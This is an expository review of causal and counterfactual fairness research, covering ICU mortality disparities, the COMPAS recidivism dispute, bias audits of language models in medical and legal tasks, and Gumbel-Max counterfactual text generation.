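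*An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025), a later study of intensive care, shows how much admission can matter. It compares death rates between Indigenous and other patients in Australia, and between African-American and white patients at a hospital in Boston. The Australian data cover more than a million patients and the American data about 39,000. The table splits the difference in death rates into its causal parts. A positive number means a higher death rate among majority patients.

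| Effect, in percentage points | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious, through age, sex and, in Australia, socioeconomic status | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Indirect, through prior health, diagnosis and severity | −2.7 | −1.3 |
| Direct | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Total difference | −0.4 | 0.8 |

The totals have opposite signs in the two countries, but each separate effect has the same sign in both. Minority patients were younger, which lowered their death rate, and arrived in worse health, which raised it. The direct effect is surprising because, among patients with the same recorded age, health and diagnosis, those from the minority were more likely to survive.

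Plečko and colleagues doubt that biology explains this, since the two minorities have very different ancestry and the advantage appeared particularly for medical admissions. They suspect the cause is poor access to primary care. If a family doctor prevents most complications in the majority, only the more severe cases reach intensive care. Minority patients arrive with complications that earlier treatment could have prevented, so as a group they are less severely ill than they appear from their records. In Australia, Indigenous people were 182% more likely than others to enter intensive care for a medical reason, but 14% less likely to enter after planned surgery.

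A causal generative model trained on these records could learn that belonging to the minority protects a patient. If the model changed an Indigenous patient's record to non-Indigenous, the predicted risk of death would rise, and an auditor might conclude that the hospital system favours Indigenous patients. The apparent advantage may instead come from worse care before admission. To investigate this, the researchers needed population figures, in addition to the intensive care records, to calculate how often each group was admitted.

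### Later work on synthetic patients and fairness checks

Synthetic records can also misrepresent patient demographics. In *MedEqualizer*, Salarian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three types of generative model on intensive-care records in which 71% of patients were white, 8% Black and 2% Asian. Many demographic groups were over- or under-represented in the synthetic records. The researchers improved the balance by adding records for under-represented groups before training, but better balance does not establish that a counterfactual record is right for any individual patient.

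Many clinical studies do not test fairness. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* covers 45 prominent articles, collected in late 2023, on predicting heart disease or COVID-19. None of them evaluated a fairness metric.

Studies that do apply counterfactual fairness often use a simplified version. *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times* checks how predictions for emergency patients change when their sex, race and insurance classifications are changed. This is again a deterministic edit, so it misses any effect race has on the prediction through the patient's other records.

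*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) uses a language model to write the counterfactual record. The researchers instruct the model to change only features that the sensitive attribute could plausibly influence. They compare these changes with a causal graph that an algorithm estimated from the same data. Agreement shows that the record fits the estimated graph, but the graph may be wrong, and they do not treat agreement as evidence of exact causal effects.

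Roy and colleagues tested what happens when such background assumptions fail. Because the causal graph is rarely known for health records, they used a simpler check that shifts features that may stand in for group membership towards another group's average. This helps determine whether a disparity comes from the model's use of those features or from faulty outcome labels. On simulated patients, the check identified the right explanation in all 144 controlled cases. When the researchers gave it the wrong features, it missed all 48 cases in which the model was at fault, and its output showed no sign of the failure.

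## What has been found in criminal justice?

Criminal records raise the same two problems as health records. Nobody knows the causal graph behind them, and the recorded outcome may poorly measure the real one. Researchers have studied both problems with data on COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. According to ProPublica, a US news organisation, the scores depend on the answers to 137 questions about the defendant, and the developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the calculation secret.

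### The dispute over COMPAS

In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported that the COMPAS recidivism score was biased against Black defendants. Their evidence came from Broward County, Florida, which uses the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters compared scores from 2013 and 2014 with arrests over the next two years. They counted any score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

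| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk score, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk score, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |

The second row shows the false positive rate and the third the false negative rate. Both errors favoured white defendants. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* objected that these rates ignore the different rates of reoffending in the two groups. It defended the score by citing predictive parity, which means that a higher-risk score is about equally reliable for both groups, as in the last row.

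The two sides were using the same figures, and simple arithmetic connects them. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of its higher-risk members who reoffend, and m the share of its reoffenders with a low score. Then

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m)

If v were 60% and m were 35% in both groups, the reoffending rates in the table would still give a false positive rate of 46% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants. An imperfect score therefore cannot be equally reliable for both groups and also make each kind of error at the same rate in both, unless the groups reoffend at the same rate.

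*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found a data-processing mistake that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake makes the first and last rows of the table unreliable but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

"Reoffending" here means a new arrest, so the difference in reoffending rates on which Equivant's defence rests may partly reflect heavier policing, as in the earlier arrest example. ProPublica cites a 2013 study of another risk score in which researchers suspected that bias in the justice system distorts the measurement of true reoffending. The number of prior offences has the same weakness, and it is one of the strongest predictors of a high score.

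US courts still use such tools. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Landscape* describes them as common in decisions about pretrial release, prison, parole and probation. An older survey, *Where Are PRAI Being Used*, lists COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) among the common national tools. The PSA's developers built it from about 750,000 cases, according to the University of New Mexico's 2025 evaluation, *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*. TechShare offers Texas magistrates a version built into their case software, according to its *Public Safety Assessment* product page. The California Courts' *Pretrial Release* page provides validation studies of four tools and 2023 recommendations for reducing bias in pretrial decisions.

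### A learned causal graph for COMPAS

Error rates do not show how race comes to be linked with the score. Rho and colleagues tried to find out by bounding the direct, indirect and spurious effects:

1. An algorithm called Fast Causal Inference finds the graphs that fit the correlations in the data. It allows for hidden common causes.
2. The researchers discard graphs that contradict background knowledge. For example, prior offences cannot influence race, and the current charge cannot influence the number of prior offences.
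3. For each remaining graph, the program samples thousands of SCMs, as described earlier. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

The third step must represent hidden causes about which nothing is known. Rho and colleagues show that a hidden variable with a limited number of states is enough if the recorded variables are categorical. Race, charge, prior offences and score, each with two values, form 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and 17 states suffice. The researchers first tried the method on 50,000 simulated records, and its intervals contained the true values of all three effects.

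The COMPAS analysis used two values for every variable. Race was African-American or other, age was under or over 30, and the number of prior offences was either 0–2 or more than 2. A score above 5 counted as high. The table gives the results in percentage points, with signs chosen so that the three effects add up to the raw gap. A positive number means a greater chance of a high score.

| Comparison | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect | Raw gap |
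|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American, compared with other | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 | 25.4 |
| Over 30, compared with under 30 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 | −20.2 |
| Male, compared with female | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 | 6.3 |

The zeros for race are exact because the learned graph has no chain of arrows from race to the score. Changing a defendant's race in this model changes nothing else, so COMPAS is counterfactually fair by construction.

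The spurious effect for race also follows from the graph. It is calculated by comparing the two groups after assigning everyone the same race, but if race influences nothing, the assignment changes nothing and the result is the raw gap. The interval of 23.5 to 27.7 points therefore estimates a gap that can be read directly from the data, 25.4 points. Its width does not measure uncertainty about what causes the gap.

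Rho and colleagues describe this result as the change in a non-Black person's risk rating if that person had been Black. That reading conflicts with their graph, in which changing a person's race would not change the rating. The result compares different people, who differ in race and in any hidden factors correlated with race.

### How the graph decides the verdict

The learned graph also differs from the one Rho and colleagues use to introduce their method. In both, prior records influence the score, but race influences prior records only in the earlier graph. Under that graph, part of the 25-point gap could be an indirect effect of race, and the score could be counterfactually unfair.

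The data alone did not rule out that influence. Fast Causal Inference often cannot determine whether one variable influences another or a hidden cause influences both, so it leaves such links unresolved. Rho and colleagues resolved them using background knowledge and allowed hidden common causes wherever they were possible. This left only one graph for each attribute, so the intervals don't include uncertainty about whether that graph is correct.

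Rho and colleagues suggest that the defendant's zip code could be the hidden common cause of race and the score. But an adult's address may be a result of race, for instance because of housing discrimination or family wealth. The zip code would then be a mediator, and its contribution to the gap would count as an indirect effect instead of a spurious one.

In ProPublica's regression, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk score, even after the reporters controlled for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and sex. An analyst who explained this remaining link with an arrow from race to the score in a causal diagram would find a direct effect of race, while one who explained it with a hidden common cause would not.

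### Coding and the choice of measure

Two-valued coding can also create part of the link that the graph has to explain. Defendants with three and twenty prior offences are coded identically. If Black defendants in the "more than two" category have more prior offences on average, some of the difference in their scores will seem unrelated to prior offences. The race variable compares Black defendants with everyone else, and Rho and colleagues warn that comparing Hispanic defendants with everyone else would have given entirely different results.

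COMPAS passes the test of counterfactual fairness for race but fails any test that counts spurious effects. Rho and colleagues prefer the second kind of test. They concede that a spurious link between race and actual reoffending might not be unfair, but argue that an algorithm that can infer someone's zip code can use that information to discriminate.

The estimated effect of age changes direction depending on the measure. The direct effect in the table is negative, so being over 30 lowers the risk rating. The interval for the effect of making a younger person older was −23.5 to 0.1 points, which just includes zero. But under the measure based on Kusner and colleagues' criterion, being over 30 would have raised the chance of a high score for people under 30 with more than two prior offences, by 3 to 37 points for those charged with a misdemeanour and by 1 to 25 points for those charged with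 a felony. For people with fewer prior offences, the sampling did not produce a stable estimate.

The results for sex are also mixed. Both intervals in the table include zero, but sex may have opposite effects in different groups. For women with few prior offences and a misdemeanour charge, being male would have raised the chance of a high score by 8 to 47 points. For women with more prior offences and a felony charge, being male would have lowered that chance by 2 to 41 points.

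The risk score may be flawed because sex has no direct effect on it. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women with a high-risk score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. The same score therefore overstated women's risk. Rho and colleagues note that letting sex influence the score directly could help correct this but would violate a rule against direct effects.

These intervals are also less conservative than the bounds described earlier. If the data don't determine an effect, the share of sampled models on each side of zero depends partly on how the program samples them. A 95% interval can therefore exclude values that fit the data. Rho and colleagues suggest using the lowest and highest sampled values to approximate the worst case.

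### Prison sentences and hidden confounders

An analyst who accepts a causal graph can still ask how much hidden confounding would change the result. In *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) account for this possible change when training a predictor. They require the direct, indirect and spurious effects all to be close to zero, which is stricter than counterfactual fairness.

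Their method limits the strength of hidden confounding with a number Γ, which the analyst chooses. Let U be a hidden confounder, z the recorded confounders and p the share of people with those confounders who belong to group a. The method assumes that

1 / [(1 − Γ)p + Γ] ≤ P(U = u | z, a) / P(U = u | z, do(a)) ≤ 1 / [(1 − 1/Γ)p + 1/Γ]

The ratio compares how common a hidden characteristic is among members of group a with how common it would be if everyone were assigned to that group. If Γ = 1, both limits are 1 and there is no hidden confounding. If Γ = 2 and p = 0.5, the limits are 2/3 and 4/3, so the characteristic may be up to a third rarer or a third more common in the group.

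Given Γ, the researchers derive the lowest and highest possible values of each effect. They then train a neural network to predict accurately while keeping the worst of these values below a chosen threshold.

They first compared three networks on simulated data. One ignored fairness, one was trained to be fair on the assumption of no hidden confounding, and one used the new method. At the second of four confounding levels, the bounds in percentage points were:

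| Network | Direct effect | Indirect effect | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6 to 14 | −25 to −14 | 82% |
| Fair if nothing is hidden | 5 to 6 | −4 to −2 | 79% |
| Fair under hidden confounding | 0 to 1 | −2 to −1 | 76% |

The new method did best, but the second network's direct effect varied by about 5 points between training runs, which is as large as the effect itself. At the third level, the new method's AUC fell to 52%, barely better than guessing, while the second network still reached 80%. A predictor that has learned almost nothing can easily meet a fairness limit. The hidden variable, as the paper specifies it, also varies very little between simulated people, so it can cause only weak confounding, which makes the simulation a mild test of the method.

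Schröder and colleagues then predicted sentence lengths for drug offenders in the US Survey of Prison Inmates. They coded race as white or non-white and used the offender's earlier sentences as the mediator. They treated a family history of imprisonment and US citizenship as hidden confounders, kept only sentences of up to a year, and set Γ to 2. The standard network predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while the new one predicted similar lengths for both groups.

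The mean squared error rose from 3.24 to 4.96, so a typical error grew from about 1.8 to 2.2 months. Most of this increase came from the fairness requirement itself. Allowing for hidden confounding raised the error only slightly above that of a fair network that assumed none. As in the law-school experiment, the error measures distance from past decisions, which may be biased.

Schröder and colleagues attribute the standard network's racial gap to historical bias, but the survey cannot establish this. It includes only people sentenced to prison, so selection bias may distort the comparison. The analyst also has to assume a limit on hidden confounding, Γ, and the guarantee holds only if the real confounding is no stronger than that.

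### What would happen if a judge released the defendant?

Criminal justice researchers also use "counterfactual" for the outcome of a different decision about the same person. Coston, Mishler and colleagues point out in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) that past decisions affect the outcomes a risk tool learns from. A judge wants to know whether a defendant would reoffend if released, but the records show what happened after earlier judges released some people and detained others.

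This can make an accurate tool look biased. Suppose there are 100 defendants in each of two groups, and 40 in each would reoffend if released. Judges detain 20 of those 40 in group 1 and release everyone in group 0. A perfect tool rates exactly the 40 potential reoffenders in each group as high-risk. But the 20 detained people have no new offence on record, so an auditor counts them as false positives. The false positive rate seems to be 20 out of 80, or 25%, in group 1 and zero in group 0.

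Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, therefore use a criterion called counterfactual equalised odds. Let R be 1 if the defendant would reoffend if released, and 0 otherwise. The criterion is

P(Ŷ = 1 | R = r, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | R = r, A = 1), for r = 0 and r = 1

The records contain R only for released defendants, so the researchers estimate it for detained defendants from released ones with similar records. This assumes that the data include everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the risk of reoffending, and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release. The method also estimates each person's chance of detention, and combines the two estimates so that moderate errors in each have less effect on the result.

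Mishler and colleagues applied this to ProPublica's data on 5,278 Black and white defendants. The data don't record pretrial release, so they counted anyone who left jail within three days as released. They then randomly changed some scores until the estimated error rates of the two groups differed by no more than 5 percentage points.

| | COMPAS | Adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, Black defendants | 43% | 39% |
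| False positives, white defendants | 24% | 42% |
| False negatives, Black defendants | 30% | 36% |
| False negatives, white defendants | 53% | 41% |
| All errors | 36% | 39% |

The original error rates are close to ProPublica's, so accounting for detention did not remove the racial gap. The adjustment removed it, but mainly by making the score less accurate for white defendants who would not have reoffended. It changed 23% of white defendants' low scores to high and 9% of Black defendants' high scores to low. Mishler and colleagues present this as an illustration and avoid strong conclusions about COMPAS, partly because the data contain only a few facts about each defendant and the three-day limit is somewhat arbitrary.

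A tool that ignores past decisions can also miss the people whom intervention helps most. Coston and colleagues tested this on more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff decide whether to investigate. A model trained on recorded outcomes underestimated the risk to children whom an investigation had helped. If staff had investigated the half of cases that this model rated riskiest, they would have investigated just over half of the cases in which the authorities later removed a child from home. With a model that predicted the risk if no one investigated, they would have investigated 73% of those cases.

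Neither paper examines what would have happened if a person had been of a different race or sex, and Coston and colleagues think asking this can do harm in such settings. They imagine a girl who is likely to fail an exam because her parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. If she had been a boy, she might not have needed a tutor, but she needs one now. A school that assigned tutors based on the risk she would have faced as a boy would deny her help because of the discrimination she had suffered.

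The argument is weaker for bail, where a high score leads to detention instead of help. But knowing what would happen after release does not remove the effect of heavier policing, because the outcome is still measured by new arrests.

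## Do large language models have biased causal beliefs of their own?

A risk tool such as COMPAS predicts one outcome from facts that people have recorded. A large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, can also generate the facts. If it is told that a person is a 24-year-old white woman, it can make up her education, her income and whether she smokes marijuana. It can also start with only the fact that someone smokes marijuana and make up their age, race, sex, education and income. It therefore has a probability for every variable given any others, and these probabilities amount to implicit beliefs about how race, education, income and drug use are connected.

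An ordinary predictor takes the link between race and income from the data, so it can only get the link to the outcome wrong, while a language model can get every link wrong. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) measures how far each of the model's links departs from the real one.

### Replacing the real mechanisms one at a time

Let A be the sensitive attribute, Z the confounders, W the mediators and Y the outcome. Plečko assumes a causal graph in which the probability of the outcome is a sum, over all values of z and w, of a product of three factors:

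P(Y = 1) = Σ P(Y = 1 | a₁, z, w) × P(w | a₂, z) × P(z | a₃)

Changing the group in a₁ alone gives the direct effect, changing it in a₂ gives the indirect effect, and changing it in a₃ gives the spurious effect. Each factor can come from a survey of real people or from the language model. Plečko replaces them one after another and recalculates all three effects each time.

In the main example, the attribute is race, the confounders are age and sex, the mediators are education and income, and the outcome is monthly marijuana use. There are four stages:

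1. Every value comes from the survey.
2. The model receives a real person's race, age, sex, education and income, and decides only whether they use marijuana.
3. The model receives race, age and sex, and also makes up the education and income.
4. The model learns only that the person is an adult living in the United States in 2023, and makes up everything.

The model answers with a short story. In one story, Sophia has a degree in environmental science, works part-time in an outdoor-gear shop and smokes marijuana monthly with friends. A second language model then extracts the values from the story. In a check of 140 extracted values, its answers matched a human reader's in 96.4% of the cases where the story gave a clear answer.

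An ordinary predictor stops at the second stage. Plečko proves that the later replacements change nothing for such a predictor, so the older causal fairness analysis is a special case of the new one.

### Stronger, weaker and reversed effects

Plečko tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, from six families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The models ranged from 4 to 70 billion parameters. The real data came from three 2023 US surveys, with 8,192 people drawn from each. The table gives the real effects in percentage points. "Minority" means African-American or Hispanic, and a positive number means the outcome is more common in the group named first.

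| Comparison | Outcome | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority and white adults | Monthly marijuana use | −3.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Minority and white adults | Diabetes | 5.7 | 2.7 | −5.2 |
| Employed women and men | Income below $50,000 | 10.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Google's Gemma 3 27B reversed the first of these effects. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Taken from Gemma | Direct effect on marijuana use | Spurious effect |
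|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3.8 ± 1.8 | 1.8 ± 1.0 |
| Outcome | −1.8 ± 2.7 | about 3.7 |
| Outcome and mediators | 4.3 ± 2.9 | 6.7 ± 3.2 |
| Everything | −1.0 ± 8.3 | 5.8 ± 8.9 |

In the survey, minority adults were less likely to use marijuana than white adults of the same age, sex, education and income. When Gemma generated the education, income and marijuana use, the same comparison showed higher use among minority adults. This difference, the direct effect, is an average over people with different levels of education and income, and it reversed only when Gemma generated those levels as well as marijuana use.

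The last row weakens the finding because, when Gemma made up the whole person, the estimate was too imprecise to show the direction of any effect. Gemma's result is also one of two case studies drawn from 270 estimates, 27 for each model, so chance may have contributed to its size.

The evidence from the other case study was stronger. When all the data came from Qwen 3.5 27B, the direct effect of minority status on diabetes went from 5.7 to −1.8 points and the indirect effect from 2.7 to −6.3, both statistically significant reversals. When Qwen predicted only the outcome, the direct effect was already close to zero, but the indirect effect was still 3.2 points. The indirect effect reversed only when Qwen also generated the person's other characteristics. An auditor who checked only Qwen's predictions for real people would have found the indirect effect about right.

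Across the three surveys, the models amplified 15% to 44% of the effects and reversed 7% to 44%, depending on the model. They weakened most of the others. Larger models did not always reverse fewer effects. Qwen 3.5 27B reversed 44%, while the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B reversed only 7%. Models from the same family were no more alike in their biases than models from different families.

Plečko describes these percentages as shares of the effects that put the protected group at a disadvantage. Each model has 21 such effects, but the percentages only fit a total of 27, so they seem to cover all the effects. For a third of the 27, the real effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero, such as the 0.2 points in the first row of the survey table, so a tiny random shift in the model's effect can count as an amplification or a reversal. The individual estimates with their intervals are better evidence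 than the percentages.

The method separates the bias a model adds from the bias it copies from the world, but only if the causal graph, which an analyst still has to draw by hand, is right. It also assumes the surveys describe the world accurately. The health survey records diagnoses, for example, so people with diabetes who rarely see a doctor may count as healthy. Cost kept Plečko from testing closed models, such as those behind the leading commercial chatbots. The method also doesn't cover backward inferences, such as guessing a person's sex from their salary.

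### Changing only the stated race or sex in medical cases

Most audits of language models use a simpler test. They change only the race or sex stated in a prompt and check whether the answer changes. This deterministic edit corresponds to the direct effect at Plečko's second stage.

Doctors give minority patients less pain treatment than white patients, and a language model could learn this from medical text. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used 50 pain cases written by a clinician and six they drafted with a language model. Each patient appeared as a man and as a woman of each of four races, with the identity either stated or implied by a name. They collected 58,080 responses and compared those for each identity with those for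 a white man in the same case.

None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On a pain scale from 0 to 10, the largest difference in the clinician-written cases was 0.17 points. Six comparisons remained significant under a weaker correction, applied within each configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, one version of DeepSeek offered opioids to Black patients about 10 percentage points more often than to white men.

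The results for opioids are less conclusive than those for pain ratings. In the clinician-written cases, the data could not rule out differences of up to about 16 percentage points in how often some models offered an opioid. Many configurations offered one to nearly every patient, so their rates could not differ much between groups. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity, with the share of white men offered the high dose ranging from 6% to 93% across models.

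Language models choose words partly at random, so they can answer the same prompt differently each time. Young and Matthews measured how often this happened, a rate they call the noise floor. One small model from Mistral gave different pain ratings in 35% of pairs of runs with the same prompt. Across all configurations, changing the patient's identity altered the answer a median of only half a percentage point more often than repeating the prompt did.

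Other medical audits have found larger effects:

- **Emergency recommendations:** *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises an audit by Omar and colleagues with 1,000 emergency cases, 32 versions of each and more than 1.7 million outputs. All nine models sent patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as for others.
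- **Adult triage:** In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Claude 3 Sonnet gave Black men an average urgency level of 2.71 and Asian men 3.10, where 1 is the most urgent. Llama 3.1 70B gave both groups about 2.47.
- **Children's triage:** Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, added one phrase about race, insurance, housing or a similar matter to each of 352 cases. The phrase changed the urgency level in 16.0% of comparisons for a general model from the Qwen family, and in 5.3% after the researchers had trained it on triage cases. The prompt had told the models to ignore such information.

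Some of the disagreement comes from the design of the audits. Aljohani and colleagues compared each altered case with one that had no extra phrase. The model's response could therefore change just because text was added, even if the model would have responded the same way to "White" and "Hispanic". They reduced random variation by having the models always choose the most probable word.

Random variation in a model's answers can look like bias in audits that don't remove it. Young and Matthews cite their own earlier audit of emergency triage, in which changing the patient's gender altered 9.9% to 43.8% of answers, depending on the model. They also cite another team's finding that a clinical program gave different decisions in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. The models and tasks differed, but random variation could account for most of a figure near 10%, though probably not most of one near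 44%.

### Stated identities, names and formats

A model's developers may have trained it to be careful when a prompt mentions race, so stating a person's race can hide a bias that a name would reveal. Young and Matthews found no such difference for pain. But in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) reports an experiment with 39 text classification tasks in which 18 of 19 models rated texts as more aggressive if they contained names associated with Black people.

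Explicit group labels in test sentences can also distort the result in the other direction. Seyyed-Kalantari and Khattak found that such labels consistently made models look disproportionately negative about white people.

The bias a model shows also depends on how the question is asked. In an experiment on charitable aid, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) found that models favoured minority applicants when rating appeals one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking the same appeals side by side. An audit that uses ratings may therefore miss a bias in a program that ranks.

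### Sentencing and other legal tasks

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the largest legal audit, took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or wealth, the judge's age or the level of the court. Sixteen models then proposed prison sentences for the resulting 177,100 versions.

The researchers estimated each detail's effect on the logarithm of the sentence length, comparing only versions of the same judgment. For each model, they counted how many of the 96 effects were significant at the 5% level, where about five would be significant by chance. With randomness set as low as possible, 14 of 15 models had significantly more than chance would explain. This test shows that irrelevant details affected the sentences, but it does not measure by how many months. It also treats the 96 results as independent, although they come from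 the same judgments.

The biases tended to match those of human judges. Where the defendant's sex mattered, women generally received shorter sentences, and where household registration mattered, people registered in rural areas tended to receive longer ones. Models whose sentences were closer to the real ones were also more biased, which suggests that they had learned the courts' sentencing patterns. The models were still poor judges, since their sentences differed from the real ones by 65 months on average.

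*Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* analyses 3,236 outputs from six models and finds that the models recommended longer sentences on average for heterosexual defendants than for LGBTQ defendants. The difference was concentrated in cases where sexual orientation was relevant to the events.

A model can also pass a swap test and still be unfair to defendants. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) varied the suspect's race and name in 20 real police reports on shoplifting and drug offences, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write more than 140,000 legal memos. They had expected racial bias but found no stark difference between Black and white suspects. The model recommended prosecution almost regardless of the facts, even when the police had clearly violated the suspect's constitutional rights or when the prompt asked for a defence lawyer's view.

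If the police stop members of one group on weaker grounds, that group will have more cases that a prosecutor should drop. A model that recommends prosecution anyway harms that group more, even though changing the race in a report does not change its recommendation. Pulvino and colleagues used an older model and suggest that newer ones may respond more to subtle cues such as names.

### What a swap leaves unchanged

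A swap test has an advantage over the causal models in earlier sections because it needs no causal graph. The auditor controls the prompt, so the test is an experiment on the program. If the answers differ by more than the noise floor, the changed words caused the difference.

But the test barely measures effects that occur through a person's circumstances. As with the deterministic edit in the arrest example, the case file still shows the arrests that heavier policing caused, so a language model that bases its advice on arrests alone passes the test.

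If a medical case doesn't mention income, changing the patient's race may also change the income implicit in the model's answer. The measured effect then includes part of an indirect effect through the model's own link between race and income. Swapping race therefore isolates its direct effect only to the extent that the prompt states the relevant circumstances. Two audits of the same model can get different results because one gives more detail about the patient.

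### Rewriting a text with the same random numbers

Running a model again with a changed prompt also doesn't show whether a particular patient would have received the same recommendation with a different race. As in the coin example, rerunning it only gives the probabilities for each group. The noise is unknown for people, but for a language model it is a list of random numbers that a developer can save and reuse.

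Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this with a method called Gumbel-Max. At each step, the model gives every possible next word t a probability pₜ. The program draws a random number gₜ for each word from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and chooses the word with the highest value of

ln pₜ + gₜ

This selects each word with exactly the probability the model assigns it. To produce a counterfactual, the program changes a word in the text, recalculates the probabilities with the model, and reuses the original random numbers.

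Suppose a model describing a woman chooses "nurse" with probability 0.6 and "engineer" with probability 0.4. For a man, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. The random numbers are 0.9 for "nurse" and 0.2 for "engineer".

| Person | Nurse | Engineer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | ln 0.6 + 0.9 = 0.39 | ln 0.4 + 0.2 = −0.72 | Nurse |
| Man | ln 0.3 + 0.9 = −0.30 | ln 0.7 + 0.2 = −0.16 | Engineer |

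This nurse would have been an engineer if she had been a man. If the random number for "nurse" had been 1.5, she would have been a nurse either way. Over many draws, half of the female nurses would still be nurses if they had been men (0.3/0.6).

The method satisfies counterfactual stability, which means the program keeps the original word unless that word has become less likely relative to some other word. With only two possible words, this works like the earlier condition that people keep their rank. Other ways of sampling give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals, so the choice of method is again an assumption. That assumption is exactly right for a program that samples this way. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual stability may not suit every application.

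They first tried the method on a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a magical island and ends up alone. When they renamed her Maeve and kept the same random numbers, the story began almost identically, but Maeve got her lost love back. Changing just the name had altered the model's probabilities enough to change the ending.

To look for bias, the researchers had two small models, Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B, generate census records, which yielded 114 and 158 fictional people with an income, respectively. They then changed each person's sex or race and regenerated the rest of the record with the same random numbers. To measure the direct effect of sex on income, they kept every other attribute that came before income unchanged. To measure the total effect, they also let the attributes between sex and income change.

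In Llama's records, men and women had the same median income, so a comparison of medians would have shown no bias. Yet most men would have earned the same or less had they been women, and most women would have earned the same or more had they been men. The total effect varied more between people than the direct effect did.

In Ministral's records, Asian Americans would have had less education if they had belonged to another race, and Native Americans and Native Hawaiians would have had more. If the Asian Americans had been Black, their jobs would have shifted from science and engineering towards the humanities.

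These counterfactuals concern fictional people, and they depend partly on the order of the columns in the record. A language model writes from left to right, so changing a word can affect only what comes after it. Sex came before occupation and income, but education came last. The total effect of sex on income therefore could not include any effect through education, which is one of the most plausible routes in the real world. The order of the columns acts as a causal graph, and a different order could give different effects.

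The method also needs the saved random numbers. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows how to infer suitable ones from a finished text, which is the abduction step for language. Researchers can then examine how a given sentence would have read after a change to the model, such as activation steering, which alters the network's internal signals. Many sets of random numbers could have produced the same sentence, so the result is a range of possible counterfactuals.

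*Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the idea to student writing, treating a language model as a stand-in for the process that produced the text. It recovers random numbers consistent with the text and reuses them to generate a similar one. An auditor could use the same approach to ask how a real applicant's letter would have read if the applicant had belonged to another group. The answer would depend on the model's own associations between group and writing, including any stereotypes.

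## How can the counterfactuals themselves be audited?

Nobody observes the true counterfactual, because a person has only one actual history. An auditor therefore can't compare a rewritten letter or record with the true counterfactual to find every stereotype or extra arrest, and has to rely on indirect checks. In the simplest checks, the auditor looks for contradictions in a generator's own output. In the most demanding, the auditor repeats the whole audit under different assumptions about the world.

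### Consistency tests

*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) proposes three tests that need neither the true counterfactual nor the true causal model. The tests rest on properties that Galles and Pearl proved in 1998 for all causal models. Let f(x, a, a′) be the image that a program makes from image x when an attribute changes from a to a′, and let d be a distance between images.

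- **Composition:** A request for no change should return the original, so the test measures d(x, f(x, a, a)). A program that returns every image untouched gets a perfect score.
- **Reversibility:** Changing the attribute and then changing it back should also return the original, so the test measures d(x, f(f(x, a, a′), a′, a)). It misses a change of the wrong size if the program undoes the same wrong change on the way back.
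- **Effectiveness:** The new image should show the requested attribute. A classifier reads the attribute from f(x, a, a′), and the test compares the answer with a′. It misses a program that ignores the original and draws somebody else who has the attribute.

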